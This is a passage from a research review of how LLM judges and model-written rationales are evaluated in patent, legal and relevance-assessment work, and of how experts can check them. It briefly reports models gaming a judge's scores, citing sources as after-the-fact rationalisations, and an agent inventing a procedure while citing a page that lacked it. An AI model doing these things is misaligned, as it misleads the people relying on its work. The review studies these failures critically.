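The averages correlate perfectly, even though the judge ranks the claims in exactly the wrong order. A company that trusted the average would file draft C, which has the best drawings but, in the attorney's opinion, the weakest claims, and good drawings would not make up for weak claims.

The real figure of 0.103 doesn't prove that the judge can't recognise weak claims. Its scores for claim strength differed from the attorney's by only 0.32 points on average, so both probably gave most drafts similar scores, leaving little difference between drafts to detect. With 22 drafts, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.5. One attorney's scores are also a weak standard for comparison. Still, the judge did best on the drawings and the supporting text, which it could inspect directly, and worst where it had to predict a legal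 dispute over earlier inventions.

Repeating the judgement would not have exposed the problem, because the judge usually gave the same draft similar scores all five times. Using the judge to improve drafts could make the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode revised its drafts using the judge's reports, their overall score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by the fourth round, compared with 6.33 without the reports. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a higher score from the judge does not show that a professional would see an improvement. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between approval and quality when they trained a model on human approval.

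### What a coherence checklist can test

Breaking quality down into specific yes-or-no questions seems safer than asking for a score. Jang and colleagues did this with the reasoning of their simulated patent examiners, using two judges and a checklist of five items:

1. The reasoning applies the right legal test.
2. Its conclusions refer to specific claim wording, prior art or passages of the application.
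3. Later stages don't contradict earlier ones without explanation.
4. The reasoning fits the examiner's assigned profile, such as strict or lenient.
5. The final decision follows from the analysis.

The checklist can catch some of the faults in PatRe's drafts, such as a conclusion that rejects 30 claims and then declares two of them allowable. But its items cover only the form of the reasoning and whether it is consistent with itself, the general legal framework and the assigned profile, not whether the decision is right. Under the fourth item, a strict examiner even gets credit for resolving doubt in favour of rejection.

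In one case about mobile communications, a lenient simulated examiner found the invention new and granted the patent, while a strict one found it obvious and refused. Both passed all five items. The patent office's appeal board had reversed the real examiner's rejection, so the strict examiner's refusal was wrong by the board's standard. Jang and colleagues regard both positions as legitimate because the law leaves room for judgement about what is obvious. Either way, nobody could have used the perfect scores to tell which decision the board would uphold.

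The checklist also does not cover objections that an examiner never considered. In 29 of the 100 cases, the board's decision involved the rule on which kinds of invention can be patented. The simulated examiners raised that rule in only one of those 29. An examiner could have skipped the decisive question and still cited the evidence carefully and reached a conclusion consistent with everything it discussed.

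The two judges' results differed even on coherence. A piece of reasoning passed if it met four or five items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.9% of the 1,400 pieces and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70.1%, with different results on 28% of them. Most of the gap came from the first item, which Sonnet marked as met 99.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol often flagged the novelty analysis as combining several documents, which the law forbids. If those flags are accurate, Sonnet was passing reasoning that contained a basic legal error. Jang and colleagues plan to compare the judges with three patent professionals to find out which is more accurate, but have not yet done so.

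### Comparing a model's reasons with the examiner's

*PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge a reference. It contains 14,536 claims from US applications on language technology, half of which examiners had rejected as indefinite (too unclear for a skilled reader to know what the claim covers). Gemma 3 27B extracted the examiners' written reasons from the office actions. The researchers checked 50 claims by hand and found every verdict and all but one of the extracted reasons correct.

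Two Qwen 2.5 models then examined the claims, with tools to search the rest of the application, and listed every problem they could find. Gemma compared each of their reasons with each of the examiner's and scored each pair from 1 to 5 on whether they identified the same issue. A score of about 4 or more (75 out of 100) counted as a match.

| | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's reasons that the model also gave (recall) | 35.4% | 25.0% |
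| Model's reasons that matched one of the examiner's (precision) | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Verdict accuracy | 54.4% | 55.3% |

The smaller model found more of the examiner's reasons but was slightly worse at deciding whether a claim was unclear. Neither model did this as well as a simple statistical classifier that used features such as length and readability (57.2%). The low precision is partly due to the prompt, which told the models to list all potential issues. The reasons in which the models expressed more confidence matched the examiner's more often.

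Three published examples show what the comparison adds. In the first, an examiner objected that the phrase "right before" didn't make clear how long before, and the model generated the same objection in fewer words. Gemma scored this match at 100. In the second, the model's explanation correctly stated that a claim referred to groups the claim had never introduced, but left out the examiner's suggestion that it should probably refer back to a different claim. Gemma scored this at 75. In the third, the examiner objected that "each highlight" implied several highlights where an earlier claim mentioned only one. The model's explanation was that "highlight panel" was not clearly defined, and Gemma scored it at 25.

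A judge without the examiner's text could easily have accepted the third objection, because it uses standard patent language and undefined terms are one of the two most common reasons in the dataset. Gemma had that text, so it only had to detect that the two objections were about different things, which takes much less legal knowledge than deciding whether "highlight panel" is clear.

### How far a reference helps

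Other studies suggest that a reference makes judges more accurate, at least when they check for specific content. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a standard method without references reached 72.3% accuracy, and one of the new methods with references reached 77.7%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a judge scored how many of an expert's teaching points each of 100 answers covered, and its scores correlated with the expert's at 0.82. Expert-written criteria can serve a similar purpose. In *PRBench* (2025), two of the three judges using such criteria agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.6 in both cases).

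For catching convincing mistakes, it is better for a judge to reject some correct answers than to accept wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on legal questions that had official answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often because a correct answer was not specific enough, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%.

But a reference doesn't guarantee a valid judge. Raina and colleagues gave their judges the Court's reasoning. PatRe gave its judge the real office action, but the judge ranked drafts no better than a simple check of the decision did. Both studies had judges score broad qualities instead of looking for particular points. Judges also often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). An examiner's finding that a document implies a feature it never mentions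 might well cause such a conflict.

Text written by models seems harder to grade than text written by people. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini met a formal standard for replacing an expert grader on solutions written by people, but not on those written by models. A judge validated on human experts' reasons may therefore be less reliable on the model-written rationales it is meant to check.

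PEDANTIC manually checked the extracted reasons but not Gemma's scores for how well the model's reasons matched the examiner's, so the recall and precision figures depend on unvalidated scores. A model may also lose points for a valid objection that the examiner didn't write down. And the method only works where an expert has already written reasons for the same case. It can show how often a tool's reasons matched examiners' reasons in the past, but someone who has just found a new document has no expert reasons to compare the tool's rationale with.

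## What readers do with a convincing wrong explanation

When no expert has explained why a document is or isn't relevant, readers have to judge the model's explanation on their own. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them a mix of right and wrong explanations and counting how often they accept each kind. Accepting the wrong ones is called over-reliance.

### Checking facts with ChatGPT's help

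In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison of model explanations and search results as aids to readers. Eighty crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) each judged 20 factual claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool others. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16. One group got no help, and the others each got one of the following: ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both of these, or two explanations arguing opposite sides. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

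Readers with explanations judged 74% of claims correctly and those with paragraphs 73%, compared with 59% for those with no help. Explanations were much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But the averages hide a large difference between claims that GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong:

| What readers saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
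| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Readers given a wrong explanation did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

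Readers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in a Bronx cemetery.

Readers who saw the paragraphs beside the explanation still did worse on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong than readers who had only the paragraphs. They also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved time. With 16 people in each group, differences of this size are uncertain.

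The experiment also can't separate trust in the explanation from trust in the verdict, because every one-sided explanation included a verdict and no group saw the verdict alone.

### Arguments for both sides

Two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance but made right answers harder to recognise. If GPT-3.5 is right 78% of the time, the last row of the table averages about 69%, which is no better than reading the paragraphs.

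Readers of two-sided explanations most often decided by choosing the side that seemed more convincing (42% of cases), so they were judging plausibility. In one example, the false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The supporting argument only repeated the claim, while the opposing argument gave his correct rank, fifth. Both sounded confident, and some readers chose the wrong one.

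In another 27% of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side. Readers treated this agreement as a clue to the right answer. A stronger model might argue the wrong side more skilfully and remove the clue, though this experiment didn't test one.

These results don't show whether aiR's counterarguments help lawyers, because aiR also gives a score, whereas Si and colleagues' readers saw two arguments and no overall verdict.

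Asking a model to question its own answer may not help readers much. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why the answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. Nine of the 16 also thought ChatGPT's explanations were somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers.

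### Answers, explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues then tested the effect of an explanation separately from that of the answer. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional assistant. GPT-4o wrote the text of the replies, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

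The replies varied in three ways: the answer was right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. These are the shares who agreed with Theta:

| Theta's reply | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

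Most of readers' agreement with wrong answers was present even without an explanation, partly because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped readers tell the two apart better than explanations did.

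Explanations had a larger effect on how satisfied people were with wrong answers. When replies had no links, the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28% if a wrong answer came with an explanation. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

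The links helped, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and participants opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. All the links were real and relevant, which isn't true of every AI search tool.

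Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it about half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

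### Does expertise protect the reader?

Experts should find it easier to spot a flaw in an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without a model, while the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

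- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often doctors followed GPT-4's diagnosis (the first one, in the case of the list) give only partial support:

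| GPT-4's output | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Doctors who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw almost no reasoning. Reading the reasoning helped doctors catch errors only when compared with seeing the ranked list. They were no less likely to follow a right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong, so they probably weren't using the reasoning to judge whether the diagnosis was right.

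GPT-4's own accuracy explains some of the benefit. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, while the first item on its list was right in 65%. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for these differences. But when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. They note that this excludes the cases where GPT-4's help mattered most. So it is unclear whether the reasoning itself made the doctors more accurate.

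The ranked list did badly because doctors usually accepted its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. A claim chart with an entry in every row might have the same effect on a patent examiner, but that is speculation.

The radiologists still rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in the other two formats, far more than the lay readers rejected in either experiment. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but expertise probably helped.

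Experience does not fully protect readers from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without written reasons, and the researchers made the first ten correct to build trust.

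Training in using AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

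The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias. But every doctor had access to GPT-4o, so the gap includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice on the same three cases. A third group without GPT-4o would have shown how much of the gap came from over-reliance.

### Before or after the reader's own judgement

All the professionals in these experiments could see the advice before making up their minds. Seeing it that early can pull a judgement towards the model's, an effect known as anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), average agreement between expert annotators and a language model rose from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.72 when the experts saw its suggestions first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers too, and its authors ask whether specialists would resist it better. Higher agreement isn't harmful in itself, since the model may have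 been right.

In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues called for research on how relevance assessors' performance changes when they see a model's rationales. They gave the example of judging whether "diabetes" is relevant to the topic "child trafficking". A rationale could explain a connection that the assessor doesn't know about, but an assessor who needs that explanation may be poorly placed to notice if the model invented the connection.

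Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested part of this with NIST's trained assessors, who saw GPT-4o's labels but no reasons. Some topics went through the usual manual process. For others, GPT-4o first removed the passages it considered non-relevant, and the assessors judged the rest either without seeing its labels or with passages grouped by label. The researchers then ranked 77 sets of search results on each topic, once by the assessors' labels and once by GPT-4o's:

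| How the assessors worked | Topics | Average match with GPT-4o's ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | 0.55 |
| Filtered passages, labels hidden | 29 | 0.62 |
| Filtered passages, labels shown | 30 | 0.72 |

Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the assessors judged different topics in each condition, so the topics may account for some of it. The assessors also overruled some of the labels they saw. For example, they raised 75 passages from "related", the lowest label they were shown, to "perfectly relevant". Upadhyay and colleagues found no obvious benefit from having people check GPT-4o's labels. Overall rankings based on the unchecked labels matched the fully manual rankings about as well as rankings based on the checked labels did.

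*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which tired assessors passively agree with the model. The paper suggests measuring this effect by comparing model labels that assessors have checked with fully manual labels. To answer the question that Faggioli and colleagues raised, researchers would also need a group of assessors who see the model's rationales.

Redgrave's expert did see rationales, but only after judging the documents himself, and he seldom changed his mind. Deciding first may have made him less likely to accept bad reasons, but it may also have made him ignore some good ones.

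Doctors in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* diagnosed cases in successive attempts as they received more of a model's output. When that output was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before the third attempt didn't reduce the effect, but the estimates are extremely imprecise.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. A reader who judges first is therefore probably harder to mislead but also harder to help. None of these studies varied only the timing of a written rationale, so they can't show how large either effect would be in a search tool. Judging first also means reading the document, so the explanation no longer saves much time.

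### Faster, more accurate or better at catching mistakes

The evidence that explanations help people oversee a model more quickly is good only when the alternative is reading the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people took about a minute per question with or without an explanation. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model took 519 seconds per case and scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, while those without took 565 seconds and scored 74%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

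Whether explanations help readers more than paragraphs do depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers with explanations were 8 points more accurate than readers with paragraphs when GPT-3.5 was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of right explanations, the two groups are equally accurate when 8*p* = 19(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 70%. GPT-3.5 was right slightly more often than this, so readers did slightly better with its explanations.

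If instead only 29% of the verdicts were right, as with aiR's "responsive" labels measured against Redgrave's expert, then at the same rates readers with explanations would be right about 50% of the time and readers with paragraphs about 61%. Real reviewers would probably become more suspicious if most of the labels they saw were wrong, so the gap might be smaller. Even so, an average from one experiment can't justify explanations in a tool with a different error rate.

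The main purpose of oversight is to catch mistakes, but explanations made lay readers more likely to accept wrong answers. Radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only the diagnosis. Shu and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to help readers decide correctly, but most explanations come from models trained for other goals.

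### From lay readers to professional search

The size of the effects in lay readers isn't a reliable guide to their size in lawyers or patent examiners. The crowdworkers had little at stake, and they were judging either claims written to fool people or questions chosen because most people get them wrong. A professional knows the relevance criterion and may reject a rationale that describes the document accurately but doesn't address that criterion.

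The finding that a well-written explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right probably does carry over. Lay readers rated explanations of right and wrong answers equally highly. Radiologists found different explanation formats about equally helpful, although one format led to far more errors. A firm that chooses a search tool because its reviewers like the explanations may therefore learn little about how well those reviewers catch the tool's mistakes.

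Self-contradiction, the clue that lay readers used most often, may become less useful. Newer models contradict themselves less in some tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with pairs of opposite questions. If they still make mistakes, their wrong explanations will be harder to recognise without checking the document.

The benefit of sources is the least certain to carry over to relevance tools. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to independent, mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one could often find the right answer. In a relevance tool, the link usually leads to a passage the model picked from the document under review. In the bicycle lamp case, a reader could confirm from that passage what the controller does but would not learn that the timer is missing.

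## How to test explanations against expert judgement

A reader with a single rationale can check only what it mentions. An organisation that runs a tool on thousands of documents can also have experts judge some of them and measure how often they agree with the tool's verdicts and reasons. The experts need to judge the documents before they read the tool's rationales, which may otherwise influence their judgement.

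### From the criterion to the second expert

1. Write down the criterion, with every condition a document must meet and a few borderline cases. This brings out disagreements about the question itself, such as whether "rules of procedure" meant the Brazilian court's own rules or its training institute's. No list covers every case, so some disagreements will surface only during labelling.
2. Have experts label a random sample before they see any verdict or rationale. This shows which verdicts they reject when the tool has had no chance to sway them. It doesn't reveal mistakes that the experts and the tool have in common.
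3. Sample rejected documents as well as accepted ones. This catches wrongly rejected documents, as the lawyers' elusion samples do. If the sample contains only documents that the model judged, it still misses those that the search never retrieved.
4. Check that each quotation exists, which a program can do. The check has to use the source itself, because a link to a real page proves little. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an AI agent that invented a software procedure, complete with commands, and cited a genuine page of official documentation that didn't contain them. In another case, an invented claim passed from one agent's notes into the final report, and a check of the report against the notes found nothing wrong. Even a check against the source accepts genuine quotations that prove nothing, like many of those from the Wikipedia articles.
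5. Check that each passage supports the feature it is supposed to prove. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of citations in AI search, has useful labels for this: supports, partial, does not support, contradicts and unclear. A passage "supports" a statement only if it justifies the whole of it, qualifications included, and the checker has to copy out the words that do so. By this standard, "lowers the brightness at a stop" gives only partial support for a lamp that dims after thirty seconds. The checker should work through the features in the criterion, not the statements in the rationale, which may leave out the missing feature, as the original lamp rationale did.
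6. Have a second expert settle conflicts without knowing which verdict is the tool's. This catches slips by the first expert. But if the second expert sees only conflicts, any verdict that changes will change in the tool's favour, as in Redgrave's review of 151 documents. Mixing in some cases on which the first expert and the tool agreed helps to correct for this, though two experts can still share a misreading.

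### Kinds of mismatch

An overruled verdict can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. These invented examples all concern the bicycle lamp that dims after thirty seconds at a standstill:

| Mismatch | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The rationale quotes "dims after thirty seconds at rest", but the document contains no such words | Searching the document for the quotation |
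| Genuine but insufficient passage | The rationale quotes "lowers the brightness at a stop" as proof of the thirty-second delay | Comparing the passage with the feature |
| Wrong criterion | The model calls a document relevant because it is about bicycle lamps, when the question was whether it discloses every feature | Comparing the reason with the written criterion |
| Missed document | The model rejects an old catalogue page that describes exactly this lamp | Sampling the rejected documents |
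| Defensible disagreement | The document gives the delay as "about half a minute", which one examiner accepts as thirty seconds and another doesn't | A second expert |

A program can filter out invented quotations. When passages are insufficient, each feature needs to be checked, and when the criterion is wrong, the instructions need to be improved. If many documents are missed, the developer has to change the search or make the model less strict.

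It can be hard to tell whether a model has applied the wrong criterion or has a defensible disagreement with the expert, because its rationale may describe the document accurately in both cases. If the written criterion is clear enough to resolve the disagreement, the model applied the wrong one. If the criterion is ambiguous, someone has to decide what it means, and until then the case shouldn't count as an error by either the model or the expert. A rationale can have several faults, so the experts should record all of them.

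### How much a sample can tell

Suppose a tool has accepted 2,000 documents as relevant. Experts judge a random 200 of them and disagree with the tool on 58, or 29%. The standard error is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 200) = 0.032, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 23% to 35%. Wilson's formula, which is slightly better, raises the upper end to 36%. The tool therefore probably accepted between 460 and 720 of the 2,000 documents wrongly.

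The experts also judge 300 of the 20,000 rejected documents and find 3 relevant ones, or 1%, so the best estimate is that the tool missed 200. But another sample of 300 could easily have contained one or seven. If such samples contained 0.62 relevant documents on average, only 2.5% of them would contain three or more, and if the average were 8.7, only 2.5% would contain three or fewer. Multiplying both averages by 20,000 / 300 gives a range of roughly 40 to 580 missed documents.

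This uncertainty also affects recall. About 1,420 of the 2,000 accepted documents (71%) are relevant. With 200 relevant documents missed, recall is 1,420 / 1,620 = 88%, but it could be as high as 97% with 40 missed or as low as 71% with 580. Even a sample with no relevant documents would not have proved that the tool missed none. If 1% of the rejected documents were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

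Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of expert labels a study needs when it also uses a model's ratings. The intervals above assume that the sampled documents are independent. If all 200 come from five topics, the intervals will be too narrow, because a tool that misreads a topic will get many of the documents on that topic wrong.

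The 29% also measures how often the model's verdicts were overruled, not how often its rationales were bad. If the second expert finds the model's verdict defensible in 15 of the 58 conflicts, the rate of clear errors falls to 43 in 200, or 21.5%. But some of the 142 correct verdicts may have bad reasons. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on misinformation detection, classes about 43% of the steps in rationales with correct verdicts as unnecessary. An unnecessary step isn't always false, but to measure the error rate of rationales, experts also have to read the ones given for correct verdicts.

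### Tests that need no expert

Some cheaper tests change the model's input and check whether the output changes as it should. *ProvenAI* (2026) separates three questions: whether an answer is right, whether its citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations. Only the removal test concerns faithfulness, and a model can do well on it while getting the answer wrong.

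The most direct test of an explanation is to remove the passage it cites. In *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, Elganayni and Saleh (2026) gave a model ten passages for each of 1,116 questions about human rights cases. They repeatedly removed one or two passages and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. A passage's similarity to the question was practically unrelated to its influence on the answer. A cited passage that looks relevant may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

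Influence was a better guide than similarity to which passages legal experts cite. Ordering 50 candidate passages by similarity put the ones experts cited in their answers 37th on average, worse than random order (about 25th). Ordering them by predicted influence raised that average to 11th for Mistral-7B and 12th for Llama-3-8B. But the influence scores of these two small models correlated at only 0.48, so a passage that influences one model may not influence another.

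If removing a passage changes the model's verdict, the passage influenced it, but an expert may still consider it the wrong passage. Namazov and colleagues used tests of this kind to extract fragments, and the legal expert rejected most of those fragments. If the verdict stays the same, the model may have ignored the passage, or another passage may contain the same information.

Substituting an unrelated document tests whether the verdict depends on the document at all. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) did this with 300 factual claims, pairing each with evidence written for other claims, so the models should have declined to decide. A 9-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict on 43 claims, 27 of them correctly, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so on 21, 17 of them correctly. Anyone who checked only the verdicts would have counted the correct ones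 as successes. Two versions of a system that must quote a passage before deciding still reached 38 and 25 verdicts, each backed by a quotation from unrelated evidence.

Declining to decide when given an unrelated document is an easy test for a model, because such a document is much easier to reject than one that lacks a single feature. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, ran a subtler test on Cohere's Command R+. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. When the model repeated the phrase in a new answer, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The researchers conclude that up to 57% of citations are rationalisations, found after the model had settled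 on its answer. That goes too far, because a relevant document may have supported the answer even before they added the phrase. The 12% is better evidence that the model sometimes cites a document merely because the words match.

A test can also keep the document and change the criterion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, required models to name the legal rule behind each verdict. In one of their illustrations, prison staff have read a prisoner's medical letters, and the model has to decide whether this violates the right to private life, then whether it violates the ban on torture. In a version with contracts, the correct answers to the two questions differed in 12 cases per model, so a model that applied the rule correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12. The six models did so in only 50% to 67% of these cases.

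A model that fails to react hasn't always ignored the rule. In another task, replacing the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the models' choices in at most 22% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the name may have been redundant because the rest of the text contained everything needed to choose. All these percentages are rough, since each model was tested on 30 cases or fewer.

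A developer could adapt this test to the lamp by replacing the timer with something the document certainly lacks, such as a built-in radio. If the model still finds every feature disclosed, its verdict can't depend on that feature. Planting known faults can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary cases. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), LLM judges checked whether cited documents were still in force, using the texts and a publisher's record. They did almost perfectly when the record was correct. When the researchers deleted some of its entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated documents than they did with the texts alone, usually without mentioning the missing entries.

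Asking a model to argue the opposite case can bring out evidence that a one-sided rationale leaves out. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined claims with conflicting evidence. The model judges could answer that the evidence conflicted, but some ruled for one side anyway. In most of these cases, the list of evidence the judge wrote just before its verdict included support for the other side, though this was less common for the two judges with downloadable weights (27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases). A well-supported opposite case is a good reason to involve an expert, but a weak one is only slight evidence that the verdict is right and no evidence of how the model reached it.

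Repeating a run with the same or equivalent wording reveals verdicts that depend on chance or phrasing. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning, five models changed between 14% and 23% of their verdicts. But getting the same result each time doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful or the verdict correct. GPT-4o-mini, for example, overrated the article on teaching hospitals in all ten runs.

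### Where to spend the experts' time

Experts can't read everything, so developers look for ways to use their labels on the documents where they matter most. The eventual aim in *LLMs as Assessors* is to let the model decide when it is confident and to send the remaining documents to people. Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, tested this kind of routing by simulation on collections that assessors had already labelled. In one of them, TREC-8, there were 86,829 pairs of topic and document. The researchers ranked 131 search systems using a mixture of human labels and labels from Llama 3.1 70B, then compared the result with the ranking from human labels alone (Kendall's tau):

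| Who labels what | About 170 human labels | About 1,360 | About 10,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label the systems' top results, no model | 0.547 | 0.699 | 0.913 |
| People label random documents, the model the rest | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| People label the model's least confident cases | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.847 |
| The same, with corrected confidence | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.925 |

The model alone scored 0.788. With small budgets, choosing the least confident cases was hardly better than choosing at random.

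Yu and colleagues found that models were as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers. When the answer was a plain yes or no, all four of their models had over 95% confidence in both correct and incorrect verdicts. If confidence is distributed the same way for both, sending experts the least confident tenth of cases catches only about a tenth of the errors, no more than sending a random tenth would.

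Contradictory choices may be a better warning sign than low confidence. Yu and colleagues showed the models pairs of passages in both orders. In about three quarters of the cases where the choice changed, the models were more than 95% confident both times. When the choice stayed the same, it was usually right. Sending contradictory cases to experts therefore seems sensible, although Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

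The method in the last row of the table uses the experts' labels to correct the model's confidence as they come in. It fits a curve that relates the model's probability to how often experts find such documents relevant. If only half of the documents with a probability of 0.9 turn out to be relevant, it treats that whole group as uncertain and sends more of it to experts. It also uses the curve to correct the labels of documents that no expert reads. It can't distinguish right from wrong verdicts with the same probability, so it still misses some confident errors. The benefit also depends on the collection. On a larger one, Robust04, the model alone already scored 0.948, and with one human label for every 64 documents, neither form of routing did better than 0.951.

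Developers can train a small model on each topic instead of correcting a general one. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, using 64 to 256 labels from one assessor for each topic. The classifiers' agreement with the assessors (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for five prompted language models, including GPT-4o. The researchers measured agreement on all the labels, which may include some used to train the classifiers. An organisation that trains such a classifier should hold back a random sample of labels to test it. Each classifier is valid only for its own topic and gives no reasons for its judgements.

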